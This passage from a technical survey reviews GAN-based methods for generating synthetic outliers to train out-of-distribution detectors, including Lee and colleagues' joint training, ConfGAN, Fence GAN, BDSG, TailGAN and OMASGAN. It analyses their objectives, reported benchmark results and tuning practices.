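Lee and colleagues interpret the KL term as pushing generated samples towards low density. They treat $\exp(\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U}\,\|\,p(x)))$ as a rough estimate of $p_{\text{in}}(x)$, assuming that the classifier is confident where familiar images are common and unsure where they are rare. The method in *Good Semi-supervised Learning that Requires a Bad GAN* also targets low-density samples, but it needs a separate model of the data's density, which Lee and colleagues avoid training by using the classifier instead. However, ordinary classifiers can be confident far from their training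 data, so the estimate is good only if the classifier is already unsure about outliers, which the joint training is supposed to achieve.

### Cooperation and competition

The generator and the classifier both minimise the KL term, while the generator and the discriminator are trained against each other. *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples* (2018) also describes the KL term as both pushing generated samples to the edge of the training distribution and regularising the classifier.

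This cooperation limits which mistakes the training can correct. Suppose the classifier is highly confident about some kind of image far from the data. A generator that competed with the classifier would produce such images, and the classifier would learn to be unsure about them. Hein and colleagues' method works this way, searching near each noise image for the picture the classifier is most confident about. In joint training, the KL term pushes the generator away from these images and the discriminator doesn't push it toward them, so the classifier may never be trained on them.

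The GAN term pulls generated images close to real ones, where the classifier is confident. The classifier then has to lower its confidence on the generated images while staying confident on the real ones. If the method tightens the acceptance region, most of the effect probably comes from this.

### What the objective favours in the ideal case

If the networks can represent any function, we can calculate which generator the objective favours from its formula. The calculation assumes ten separable classes and natural logarithms, and starts by comparing two generators.

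The first generator produces only images that never occur in the data. A perfect discriminator distinguishes them from real images, so both GAN terms are 0. The classifier can assign probability 1 to the correct class for every real image and equal probability to all classes for every generated one, so the other terms are also 0, as is the total loss.

The second generator copies the data distribution exactly, so the discriminator outputs one half everywhere and the GAN terms add up to $2\log\frac{1}{2} = -1.386$. With $\beta = 1$, the classifier minimizes the sum of cross-entropy and divergence by giving the right class a probability of 0.55, as calculated earlier, and each of the others 0.05. The cross-entropy is then 0.598 and the divergence is 0.453, so the total is $0.598 + 0.453 - 1.386 = -0.335$.

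The generator minimises the total, so copying wins, and the classifier's confidence on real data falls from 1 to 0.55. A larger $\beta$ makes copying more expensive:

| $\beta$ | Confidence on real data if the generator copies | Cross-entropy | $\beta \times$ KL | GAN terms | Total for copying | Total for disjoint samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.598 | 0.453 | −1.386 | −0.34 | 0 |
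| 2 | 0.40 | 0.916 | 0.453 | −1.386 | −0.02 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 1.124 | 0.423 | −1.386 | +0.16 | 0 |

The two generators tie at a $\beta$ of about 2.08. Lee and colleagues tried values only up to 2, and at all of them the ideal objective favours a generator that copies the data over one whose samples avoid it.

Raising $\beta$ further does not solve the problem, because the generator can also copy only part of the data. At $\beta = 3$, a generator that reproduces one sixth of the data reaches a total of −0.13, lower than with either a full copy or disjoint samples. Disjoint samples are never the best choice, however large $\beta$ is. If a generator reproduces one ninth of the data and the classifier is completely unsure about that ninth, the KL term is 0, the cross-entropy is $\frac{1}{9}\log 10 = 0.256$, and the GAN terms add up to −0.361. The total is therefore −0.105 for every $\beta$,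 and a better classifier could only lower it.

The calculation also doesn't favour disjoint samples that are close to the data. A perfect discriminator separates a slightly malformed digit from real data as easily as it separates static, so the total is 0 in both cases.

Finite networks may behave differently. A real discriminator's output changes gradually between similar images, so an image close to the data usually gets a higher value than static, which tends to push generated images closer to the data. A real classifier's output also changes gradually, so it cannot give a confident prediction for a real image and a completely uncertain one for a nearly identical generated image. The KL term therefore tends to keep generated images some distance from the data. Training also moves the weights in small steps from a random start, so it may not reach the lowest possible total, and the generator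 may be unable to copy the data well. Training real networks could plausibly produce samples along the boundary, but the objective alone does not guarantee this.

### Where the generated samples land

Lee and colleagues tested the generator on two round clouds of points in a plane. An ordinary GAN placed its samples in the dense parts of the clouds, while theirs placed them around the edges. They also trained both kinds of GAN on MNIST. Their generator's images looked less like digits than the ordinary GAN's, though some still resembled new digits.

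In both tests they trained the classifier first and then kept it fixed. In the test with points in a plane, they drew the classifier's training outliers from a square around the clouds of points. Vernekar and colleagues object that this classifier had already learned where the nearby outliers were and could guide the generator to them.

Vernekar and colleagues repeated the experiment with two clouds of their own and trained all three networks together from the start. After much tuning, the generated points ended up close to the clouds, but they covered only part of the boundary and lacked variety. Training on them did little to help the classifier reject outliers. The researchers suggest that the loss rewards samples wherever the classifier is unsure, without requiring them to cover the whole boundary. They expect the problem to be worse in higher dimensions.

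### Results on small images

Lee and colleagues presented their main experiments at a conference in 2018. All images measured 32 by 32 pixels. The classifier was a VGG network, a standard convolutional design, with 13 layers, and the generator and discriminator were convolutional networks too. The score was the largest softmax probability. The table gives the outlier rejection rate at 95% acceptance:

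| Known classes | Test outliers | Ordinary training | Joint training | Joint training with pull-away term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN (scenes) | 14.0% | 39.1% | 49.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet (objects) | 13.6% | 35.0% | 44.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | 13.7% | 25.4% | 13.2% |
| SVHN | LSUN | 46.3% | 98.9% | 100.0% |
| SVHN | TinyImageNet | 49.0% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 47.4% | 90.1% | 92.3% |

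Joint training improved every rate. Accuracy on the known classes rose from 80.1% to 81.4% for CIFAR-10 and stayed at 93.8% for SVHN. The SVHN house-number classifier became almost perfect at rejecting scenes and objects. The CIFAR-10 classifier improved a lot in relative terms but still accepted about 61% of the scenes.

The CIFAR-10 classifier also started unusually low, with an AUROC of 41% against LSUN and 47% against house numbers after ordinary training. This means it tended to score outliers as more familiar than images from its own classes. Joint training raised these figures to 75% and 67%.

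The last column of the table shows results with a pull-away term added to the generator's loss. This term is the average squared cosine similarity between pairs of generated images in a batch, and lowering it makes the images less alike. Adding the term raised the rejection rate by about ten percentage points for scenes and objects, but for house numbers it removed the entire benefit of joint training. Lee and colleagues treat the term as optional because it complicates training and its gains are small or debatable.

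They also tested whether the boundary-seeking generator was necessary by training an ordinary GAN to imitate the in-distribution data, then using its images as the outliers in the confidence loss. This often improved rejection, but joint training did better for every pair of image sets. Because the control's generator had no KL term and also stayed fixed while the classifier trained, the comparison supports using the KL term and joint training together but doesn't show how much each contributes.

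The classifier's expected calibration error also gives some indication of whether the generator simply copied the data, as the ideal calculation would predict. This error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of test images with similar confidence. For the jointly trained SVHN classifier, it was 5.1%. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than this error, so with an accuracy of 93.8% it was at least 88.7%, assuming both figures describe the same classifier. If the generator had copied the data perfectly, average confidence could not have exceeded 55% with $\beta = 1$ or 85% with $\beta = 0.2$. So unless $\beta$ was very small, training did not end with a perfect copy, though a partial copy remains possible.

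### Outliers used for tuning

Joint training updates the networks' weights using only in-distribution data, and Lee and colleagues call it remarkable that it works so well this way. However, they chose $\beta$ using 1,000 images from each set of test outliers, and an appendix shows that they chose the batch size and learning rate in the same way. They had up to 126 combinations to choose from (21 values of $\beta$, two batch sizes and three learning rates), and they reported the best test result for each method.

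Choosing settings this way gives the method information about the outliers it will face. Since $\beta$ affects where the generated images lie, tuning it for LSUN can move them to where they help most against LSUN. One of the 21 values was 0, which removes the penalty on generated images and leaves ordinary training. The tuned method could therefore revert to the baseline whenever the generated images did harm, which makes it less impressive that it never did worse than the baseline.

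The published rates thus show what the method can achieve when 1,000 examples of the relevant outliers are available, not how well it would do against an unknown kind. They also may not describe a single rejection region. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) reports that the method trains and tunes a new network for each set of test outliers, whereas a deployed system has to use one network for all inputs.

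Hendrycks and colleagues ran the published code under stricter conditions. They kept its default settings but used a stronger classifier, a wide residual network, and tested a single model on all the outlier sets. Joint training raised the average AUROC from 88.1% to 89.6% for CIFAR-10 and from 67.2% to 69.3% for CIFAR-100. They also measured the share of familiar images that the system rejects when the threshold catches 95% of outliers. This share worsened from 32.3% to 37.3% for CIFAR-10 and barely changed for CIFAR-100, from 66.6% to 66.2%.

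The benefit was much smaller than in the original experiments. Two likely reasons are the lack of tuning and the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, which was already far better and so left less room for improvement. Hendrycks and colleagues did not try the method on classifiers for TinyImageNet or for Places365, a large collection of scenes, because this kind of GAN could not generate such images stably.

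Vernekar and colleagues compared joint training on MNIST with ODIN, which needs no outliers to train the network. ODIN takes an ordinary classifier, divides its logits by a constant and slightly alters each image before scoring it. It did at least as well as joint training on all seven sets of test outliers. On notMNIST, for example, it rejected 88.7% of the letters, about 15 percentage points more. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, however, Lee and colleagues had found that their classifier with the plain softmax score typically beat an ordinary classifier with ODIN.

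### An application to driving

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception*, Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues (2020) adapted joint training to pictures of road users and other objects from two driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes. The KITTI classifier had four classes, including cars and pedestrians, and the nuScenes classifier had ten. The test outliers came from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The pictures were 192 by 256 and 128 by 128 pixels, considerably larger than those in the original experiments.

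The original GAN was unstable on these pictures, so Nitsch and colleagues redesigned the generator and discriminator. They also gave the penalty a fixed weight of 1 and reversed the divergence to $\mathrm{KL}(p(x)\,\|\,\mathcal{U})$. Unlike the original divergence, the reversed form has an upper limit of $\log K$, which is 2.30 for ten classes.

Detection accuracy, the share of images correctly accepted or rejected at the best possible threshold, rose from 52.0% to 84.6% for KITTI and from 83.9% to 87.4% for nuScenes. The KITTI figure may be misleading because two other combinations of training and score also reached exactly 84.61%. This would happen if outliers made up 84.61% of the test images and the best threshold rejected every image.

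A more informative measure is the area under the precision-recall curve. With familiar images as the positive class, precision is the share of accepted images that are familiar, and recall is the share of familiar images that the system accepts. Changing the score improved this measure more than joint training did. The alternative score was the cosine similarity between an image's logits and the average logits of its predicted class:

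| Training | Score | KITTI | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Largest probability | 62.1% | 64.5% |
| Joint | Largest probability | 79.0% | 75.0% |
| Ordinary | Cosine similarity | 81.3% | 88.8% |
| Joint | Cosine similarity | 89.9% | 91.5% |

Joint training still helped with the better score, by 8.5 percentage points for KITTI and 2.7 for nuScenes. The choice of score could also change the decision on a single image. The jointly trained nuScenes classifier accepted a picture of a Viennese horse-drawn carriage when the score was the largest probability, but rejected it with cosine similarity.

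### Larger and more varied images

Results on datasets with 100 classes are much worse. Du, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dream the Impossible*, compared a GAN-based method with other ways of producing outliers. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), which contains the same figures for ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, identifies this method as that of Lee and colleagues. The rejection rates are averages over four outlier sets for ImageNet-100 and five for CIFAR-100:

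| Known classes | Training | Outlier rejection rate at 95% acceptance | Accuracy on known classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | Ordinary | 51.9% | 87.6% |
| ImageNet-100 | With GAN | 14.6% | 79.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 19.9% | 79.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | With GAN | 12.6% | 70.1% |

In this comparison, training with a GAN made the classifier worse at both tasks. The lower accuracy may be because some generated images looked like familiar ones, so the classifier learned to be unsure about images it should have recognised, but the figures alone are not enough to confirm this.

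*BOOD* (2025) lists the same CIFAR-100 figures, and *Beyond Empirical Support* (2026) lists the same ImageNet-100 figures. Separate training runs are unlikely to produce identical figures, so the repetition doesn't add independent evidence that the method fails at this scale.

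## Other objectives for the generator

In joint training, the KL term pushes generated images away from outliers that the classifier is confident about, even though the classifier most needs to train on those outliers. The generated images can also cluster along one part of the data's boundary. Several researchers have therefore proposed other losses for the generator, which differ in where they place the images and how they keep them apart.

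### Outliers that the classifier is confident about

Kumar Sricharan and Ashok Srivastava, in *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples*, reverse the generator's goal. In joint training the generator lowers $\log(1-D)$ plus $\beta$ times the KL term. In their method, ConfGAN, it raises almost the same sum:

$$\max_G \; \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log(1-D(G(z))) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p(G(z))\,\|\,\mathcal{U})\right]$$

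The classifier still minimises the confidence loss, so it and the generator now push the KL term in opposite directions. The sign of the GAN term changes too, so the generator now maximises $\log(1-D)$, which is highest when $D$ is 0. Its updates therefore make its images easier to tell from real ones, as do the discriminator's.

These changes allow the samples to range further from the data. The GAN term now only pushes generated images away from the data instead of pulling them towards it, and the push fades once $D$ is close to 0. A slightly malformed digit and a patch of static then do equally well on this term, so the classifier's confidence determines which one the generator is trained to produce. Ordinary classifiers can be very confident on images far from their training data. The generator can find such images, and the classifier can learn to be less confident on them.

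The generator and the classifier use different versions of the divergence. The generator's version, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\mathcal{U})$, is highest when one class has all the probability. The original, $\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U}\,\|\,p)$, would be a poor target for the generator because it is also infinite when the probability is split evenly between two classes and the others have none, which is not a confident prediction. The classifier keeps the original version because it gives stronger gradients. If a ten-class classifier gives one class 99.91% and each of the others 0.01%, the gradient with respect to the largest logit is 0.90 for the original divergence and 0.008 for the reversed one.

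The value of $\beta$ matters because the classifier is also confident about real images. If the generator copies a real image and the discriminator outputs one half, the GAN term worsens the generator's objective by 0.69, while the KL term improves it by at most $\beta \log K$. With ten classes and $\beta = 0.1$, that improvement is at most 0.23, so copying makes the objective worse overall. With 47 classes and $\beta = 1$, it is up to 3.85, and copying could improve the objective once the classifier is unsure about the outliers the generator can reach.

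ConfGAN has no term that spreads the samples out. If they cluster in one region, the classifier's confidence there drops, and the generator's objective then favors samples elsewhere. The outliers may therefore cover many regions during training, though not all at once.

Sricharan and Srivastava tested both of these settings, using the largest softmax probability as the score. With 47 classes of handwritten characters, joint training produced images that looked like complete characters. ConfGAN produced well-defined but incomplete parts of characters, so it did not simply copy the data. It rejected pictures of clothing almost as well as a classifier trained on those pictures. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, ConfGAN was better than joint training at rejecting images of house numbers and images from ImageNet and LSUN, improving AUROC by about 12% on average. The comparison does not show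 which change was responsible, since ConfGAN reverses the signs of both the GAN term and the KL term.

### A chosen level of the discriminator's score

The next group of methods trains one-class detectors, which classify an input as familiar or unfamiliar without assigning it to a known class. Pang, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection*, distinguish two ways of using GANs to train them. Some methods train the generator to reproduce the familiar data and score a test image by how much it differs from its generated counterpart. Others train a discriminator against generated samples from the edge of the data and use the discriminator's output as the score.

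Ngo, Winarto and colleagues (2019), in *Fence GAN*, take the second approach. They define the boundary of the data as the set of points where the discriminator's output equals a chosen number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The generator's loss has two parts, which they call the encirclement loss and the dispersion loss:

$$L_G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\left|\alpha - D(G(z_i))\right| + \beta\,\frac{1}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|G(z_i)-\mu\|}$$

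Here $N$ is the number of samples in a batch and $\mu$ is their average. The encirclement loss falls as a sample's score approaches $\alpha$ from either side. If scores decrease with distance from the data, minimizing this loss moves samples outwards from dense areas and inwards from remote ones. The dispersion loss falls as the samples move away from $\mu$.

The discriminator's loss has an extra weight $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, on generated samples:

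$$L_D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[-\log D(x_i) - \gamma\log(1-D(G(z_i)))\right]$$

As generated samples get closer to the real data, the discriminator cannot give them all low scores without also giving low scores to some real images. A small $\gamma$ penalises mistakes on real images more than mistakes on generated ones, so the decision boundary is less likely to exclude real images.

With an ideal discriminator, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ together determine how much of the data the generator reproduces. The discriminator's output is $p_{\text{in}}(x)/(p_{\text{in}}(x)+\gamma p_G(x))$, so for every generated sample to score exactly $\alpha$, the generator's density must be $(1-\alpha)/(\alpha\gamma)$ times the data's density wherever it places samples. Because the generator's density must integrate to 1, it reproduces a part of the data that contains a share $\alpha\gamma/(1-\alpha)$ of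 the total. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 1$ the share is 1, as in an ordinary GAN. Ngo and colleagues used $\alpha = \gamma = 0.1$ for MNIST, which gives 1.1%, and $\alpha = \gamma = 0.5$ for CIFAR-10, which gives 50%.

The encirclement loss leaves open which part of the data the generated samples cover, but the dispersion loss favours the part furthest from the centre. In a round two-dimensional normal distribution, the outermost 1.1% of the data lies more than 3.0 standard deviations from the centre, and the outermost half lies more than 1.2 away. In this ideal case, low values of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ put the generated samples in a thin outer ring.

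#### The unbounded logarithm

The encirclement loss tends to minus infinity as $D(G(z))$ approaches $\alpha$, and its gradient with respect to $D$ is $1/(D-\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the gradient is 2.5 for a sample that scores 0.9, 100 for one that scores 0.51 and 10,000 for one that scores 0.5001. The gradient of a squared difference would instead shrink to zero at $\alpha$.

Large gradients near the target score $\alpha$ make it hard for samples to settle there. A step of ordinary gradient descent can carry a sample's score past $\alpha$, where the gradient has the opposite sign. A single sample very close to $\alpha$ can also outweigh the rest of its batch. Ngo and colleagues trained the generator with Adam, an optimiser that rescales gradients by their recent size. This limits the size of each step but doesn't stop one sample from outweighing the others. The loss also has no minimum,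 so a very low value may only mean that a few samples score almost exactly $\alpha$.

Their CIFAR-10 experiment is consistent with this problem. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the generated images' scores averaged 0.543 but covered the whole range from 0 to 1. The gradients are a plausible cause, though the experiment did not test this. Ngo and colleagues say that the spread did not significantly affect detection.

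#### Good and bad runs in two dimensions

Ngo and colleagues trained five models on points from a single two-dimensional normal distribution, for 30,000 epochs each. With well-chosen settings, the generated points formed a tight ring around the data and the discriminator gave high scores only inside it. The other four models failed:

- An ordinary GAN produced points that were indistinguishable from the data, and the discriminator's boundary did not surround the data.
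- In another run, the generated points gathered in one small region, and the discriminator accepted most of the plane.
- One model did form a ring, but a loose one, and the boundary was some distance from the data.
- A Fence GAN with other settings ended much like the ordinary GAN, with overlapping points and a poor boundary.

The method therefore needs careful tuning even for one round cluster. A researcher can see which settings work in two dimensions, but this is much harder with images.

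The dispersion loss also doesn't guarantee coverage. If half the samples are at $(-3, 0)$ and half at $(3, 0)$, their average distance from the centre is 3, the same as for a full ring of radius 3. Data in several clusters are also a problem, because the common centre may lie in the gap between them, and the loss then pushes samples out of that gap.

#### Tests on images

Ngo and colleagues tested Fence GAN on MNIST by treating each digit in turn as anomalous and the other nine as familiar. They trained on 80% of the familiar images and used the discriminator's output as the score. For every digit but one, Fence GAN had a larger area under the precision-recall curve than four earlier methods based on GANs or autoencoders.

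In the same kind of test on CIFAR-10, Fence GAN had an AUROC of at least 60% for every held-out class and did better than the other methods on all but one. For birds, which were difficult for every method, it reached 60%, compared with just over 50% for GANomaly, the strongest earlier method.

An AUROC of 60% is still a weak result. When ships were the anomalous class, their average score was 0.521, while aeroplanes, one of the familiar classes, averaged 0.505. The detector therefore rated aeroplanes as slightly more unusual than ships on average. The ships' scores clustered around 0.3 and 1.0, so the detector rated many ships as entirely familiar.

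### The edge of the data's support

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce. Dionelis, Yaghoobi and Tsaftaris developed three methods that place samples at the boundary of the support. They argue that Fence GAN has trouble with separate clusters because it estimates the data distribution and its boundary at the same time. Their methods first train a model of the data, then train a second generator, $B$, to find the boundary.

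#### BDSG

Dionelis, Yaghoobi and Tsaftaris (2021), in *Boundary of Distribution Support Generator (BDSG)*, begin with an invertible network. Such a network matches each image with exactly one noise vector, which makes it possible to calculate an estimated density $\hat{p}(x)$ for any image. The boundary generator then minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\hat{p}(B(z_i)) + \lambda_1 \min_j \|B(z_i)-x_j\| + \frac{\lambda_2}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{\|z_i-z_j\|}{\|B(z_i)-B(z_j)\|}\right]$$

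The density term pushes samples out of the dense areas, and the distance term pulls each one towards its nearest training image. The last term, called the scattering term, divides the distance between two noise vectors by the distance between the images they produce. For two noise vectors 2 units apart, the ratio is 0.5 if their images are 4 units apart and 200 if their images are 0.01 apart. Unlike Fence GAN's dispersion loss, this term penalises two tight clumps on opposite sides of the data, because the samples within each clump are close together.

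In tests on two-dimensional data with one cluster and with two, BDSG formed boundaries around the clusters. Its samples collapsed when Dionelis and colleagues removed the scattering term. In the two-cluster test, Fence GAN left the boundary between the clusters incomplete.

On MNIST, the density term fell to zero during training and stopped affecting the samples, so their final positions depended on the distance and scattering terms. On average, they ended up about 0.8 from the nearest training image, whereas the closest images of two different digits are about 10 apart.

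At test time, BDSG rejects an image if its estimated density is below a threshold. With one digit held out, its average AUROC was higher than that of three earlier methods. On CIFAR-10, it also beat two of them on average. However, the boundary generator is not used for scoring, and its training started only after the density model's had finished. These results therefore measure how well the density model detects outliers, not whether the generated samples tightened the acceptance region.

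#### TailGAN

TailGAN replaces the invertible network with a GAN that also provides a density estimate. Dionelis, Yaghoobi and Tsaftaris (2021), in *Tail of Distribution GAN (TailGAN)*, copy this GAN's weights into the boundary generator before training it. The samples thus start inside the data and move outwards. The loss has the same three kinds of term as BDSG plus one intended to increase entropy:

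$$w_e\,\hat{p}(B(z))\log\hat{p}(B(z))$$

They present this term as a way to spread the samples, but as written it depends only on the density at each point, not on the distances between samples. The sum of this term and the density term, which has a weight of 1, is lowest where $\hat{p} = e^{-1-1/w_e}$, or 0.14 when $w_e = 1$. The two terms therefore set a target density, much as Fence GAN sets a target discriminator score, and the scattering term keeps the samples apart.

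The test score combines the estimated density with the distance to the nearest training image. In a test on baggage X-rays, the average distance was 319 for normal bags, 741 for bags containing objects such as knives and bottles, and 1,274 for CIFAR-10 photographs. Here too, the score does not use the boundary generator, so these figures give little evidence about whether its samples are useful.

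#### OMASGAN

Generated samples do help train the detector in the third method, which Dionelis, Yaghoobi and Tsaftaris (2021) describe in *OMASGAN*. It needs no density estimate. The first stage trains a GAN, $G$, on the familiar data, along with a discriminator that can estimate an f-divergence. This is a family of measures of how much two distributions differ, which includes the Jensen–Shannon and KL divergences. In the second stage, the boundary generator minimises

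$$-m(B, G) + \mu\, d(B, G) + \nu\, s(B)$$

Here $m$ is the divergence between the boundary samples and those of the first GAN, $d$ is the distance from a boundary sample to the nearest sample of that GAN, and $s$ is the scattering term from BDSG. The minus sign makes the boundary generator maximise the divergence, which moves its samples off the data, while the distance term keeps them close to it.

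The third stage trains a new generator, $G'$, to imitate the data while avoiding the boundary samples. Finally, a detector $J$ learns to output 1 for boundary samples and 0 for real images and samples from $G'$. The score of a test image is $J$'s output plus a weighted estimate of the divergence between the image and the distribution of $G'$.

With one class held out, the average AUROC was 85% on MNIST and 71% on CIFAR-10. An experiment that stopped after different stages gave the following averages:

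| Stage | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| First GAN | 59% | 57% |
| After retraining the generator | 71% | 64% |
| With the detector $J$ | 84% | 71% |

This is better evidence than the BDSG or TailGAN results that generated outliers help, because both improvements came from stages that train on them. Dionelis and colleagues also chose the settings using only familiar images, whereas Lee and colleagues tuned joint training using examples of the test outliers.

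The experiment did not test cruder outliers, so it does not show whether the samples need to lie on the boundary. In another test, with a single CIFAR-10 class as the familiar data, OMASGAN had an average AUROC of 85%. GOAD did slightly better without a generator, by training a classifier to recognise a fixed set of rotations and other transformations of familiar images.

### Filling the space between classes

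*Good Semi-supervised Learning that Requires a Bad GAN*, by Dai, Yang and colleagues, proposes a "complement generator" that covers a bounded region of feature space except the dense areas of the known classes, rather than only a thin boundary around those areas. Each point in feature space is the output of the network's last hidden layer. Dai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training against such a generator puts the boundaries between classes in areas with little data.

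The practical version trains the generator to minimise

$$-H(p_G) + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_G}\left[\log p_{\text{in}}(x)\,\mathbb{1}[p_{\text{in}}(x)>\epsilon]\right] + \left\|\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_G}h(x)-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_{\text{in}}}h(x)\right\|^2$$

The entropy $H(p_G)$ measures how spread out the samples are. The density term penalises samples only where the density is above $\epsilon$, so it doesn't push them further away once they are below that threshold. The last term, feature matching, keeps the average features $h$ of generated images close to those of real ones. On its own, feature matching allows collapse, because a generator can satisfy it by producing only images whose features are close to the average.

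The method needs a pretrained PixelCNN++ density model. GANs do not provide their own entropy, so Dai and colleagues either train an additional encoder to estimate it or use the pull-away term.

"Good Semi-supervised Learning that Requires a Bad GAN" reports no score for rejecting outliers, because its method was designed for semi-supervised learning. On SVHN with 1,000 labelled images, adding the pull-away term to feature matching cut the error rate from 6.8% to 4.6%. Adding the density term to the full method only reduced it from 4.25% to 4.19%. The paper attributes this to the generated house numbers, few of which were realistic enough for the density term to correct. On MNIST, where many samples did look like real digits, the density term reduced the average number of test errors from 85 to 79.5, which is less than the standard deviation between runs of about ten errors.

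*How Does GAN-based Semi-supervised Learning Work?* (2020) argues that requiring a generator to fill the whole complement is too strict. For semi-supervised learning, it is enough that some generated point has features that are a linear combination of those of two real points, at least one of them labelled. Rejecting outliers is harder, because one sample in the gap between two classes may help to place the boundary between them but does little to separate the classes from the rest of the space.

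### Images that fit no class in particular

Two further methods train multi-class classifiers and, like joint training, have the generator and classifier cooperate. *Adversarial Reciprocal Points Learning for Open Set Recognition* (2021) gives each class a learned "reciprocal point", which represents everything outside that class. The logit for a class is the distance from the image's features to that class's reciprocal point, so an image of a cat should be far from the reciprocal point for cats.

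The generator's loss rewards "confusing samples", which fool the discriminator while staying close to all the reciprocal points. Fooling the discriminator moves an image's features towards a known class and so away from some of these points. The requirement to stay close to all of them pulls the features back until the distances are equal. This gives equal logits and a uniform prediction, so the effect is similar to that of the KL term in joint training. *On the link between generative semi-supervised learning and generative open-set recognition* (2023) points out that the generator and the classifier maximise the same term on generated images. The generator does this by moving the images towards the reciprocal points, while the classifier moves the points towards the images.

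Hu, Ou and colleagues (2020), in *Multidimensional Uncertainty-Aware Evidential Neural Networks*, use a classifier that outputs an amount of evidence $e_k \ge 0$ for each class instead of a probability. Their score is the vacuity, which measures the lack of evidence:

$$\mathrm{Vac}(x) = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(e_k(x)+1)}$$

With three classes, the vacuity is 1 when there is no evidence for any class and 0.02 when there are 49 units of evidence for each, although the predicted probabilities are uniform in both cases. Vacuity can therefore separate an unfamiliar image from a familiar one whose class is unclear, such as a photograph of the common side of a euro coin.

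The generator belongs to a Wasserstein GAN. In this kind of GAN, the discriminator outputs an unrestricted number instead of a probability, and the gap between its averages on real and generated images estimates how far apart the two distributions are. Hu and colleagues train the generator to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_z\left[D(G(z)) + \beta\,\mathrm{Vac}(G(z))\right]$$

The classifier learns to label real images and to assign high vacuity to generated ones. The generator's objective has no spread term. Its samples vary because they start far from the data and move closer during training, and the classifier trains on all of them. Hu and colleagues stop training when the estimated distance to the data levels off, because the classifier might otherwise forget what it learned from the distant samples.

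With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, they report an AUROC of 99.5% against CIFAR-100 and 100% against house numbers. Joint training reached 84.0% and 80.5%, but with a different network, because they could not get acceptable accuracy with their own.

The CIFAR-100 result is surprisingly good. An AUROC of 99.5% implies that the classifier rejects at least 90% of outliers when it accepts 95% of familiar images, whereas the classifiers that Bitterwolf and colleagues trained with real photographs as outliers rejected at most 46%. Hu and colleagues considered outlier detection when choosing their settings, which may have helped, but this alone seems unlikely to explain the gap. The result needs independent confirmation before it counts as strong evidence for the method.

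### The objectives side by side

The table lists how each loss affects the generated samples and includes joint training for comparison. "Multi-class" methods train a classifier for the known classes, while "one-class" methods only separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

| Method | Type | Attraction | Repulsion | Spread term | Score at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | Multi-class | Real images, through the discriminator | Images the classifier is confident about | Optional pull-away term | Largest probability |
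| ConfGAN | Multi-class | Images the classifier is confident about | Real images, through the discriminator | None | Largest probability |
| Fence GAN | One-class | Discriminator score of $\alpha$ | Scores above or below $\alpha$ | Distance from the samples' centre | Discriminator's output |
| BDSG | One-class | Nearest training image | High estimated density | Scattering term | Estimated density |
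| TailGAN | One-class | Nearest training image | High estimated density | Scattering term, plus a term intended to raise entropy | Estimated density and distance to the nearest training image |
| OMASGAN | One-class | Nearest sample of the first GAN | The first GAN's distribution, through an f-divergence | Scattering term | Detector's output plus a divergence |
| Complement generator | Multi-class | Average features of real images | Density above $\epsilon$ | Entropy estimate or pull-away term | None for rejection |
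| Reciprocal points | Multi-class | Real images and all reciprocal points | Unequal distances to the reciprocal points | None | Based on distances to the reciprocal points |
| Evidential Wasserstein GAN | Multi-class | Real images, through the discriminator | Images with evidence for any class | None | Vacuity |

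## Exploring from a few real outliers: the SEE-OoD method

Most of the generators described so far learn from familiar data alone, but some applications also have a few real outliers. For example, a factory that sorts product defects by type may have a handful of pictures of a defect that isn't one of its classifier's categories. Training on so few pictures risks overfitting, where the classifier learns to reject those pictures and little else.

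SEE-OoD, which Song and colleagues released in October 2023, trains a classifier on a few real outliers together with a generator meant to explore beyond them. It builds on WOOD, an earlier method without a generator.

### The Wasserstein score

*WOOD* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) scores an image by the Wasserstein distance from the classifier's prediction to the nearest fully confident prediction, one that gives a single class all the probability. The Wasserstein distance is the lowest cost of turning one probability distribution into another by moving probability between classes, with the cost of each move set by a cost matrix. A high score marks an image as unfamiliar.

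Finding a Wasserstein distance usually means searching over many ways to move the probability. Here there is only one, because everything has to end up in class $k$. If every move between two different classes costs 1, the total cost is the probability that starts outside class $k$, or $1 - p_k(x)$. The nearest confident prediction is the one for the most probable class, so the score is

$$S(x) = \min_k\,[1 - p_k(x)] = 1 - \max_k p_k(x)$$

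For a prediction of 70%, 20% and 10%, the three distances are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9, and the score is the smallest of these, 0.3. With equal costs, the Wasserstein score is one minus the baseline score of Hendrycks and Gimpel, so both scores rank images from familiar to unfamiliar in the same order. The Wasserstein score ranges from 0 to $1 - 1/K$, which is 0.9 for ten classes.

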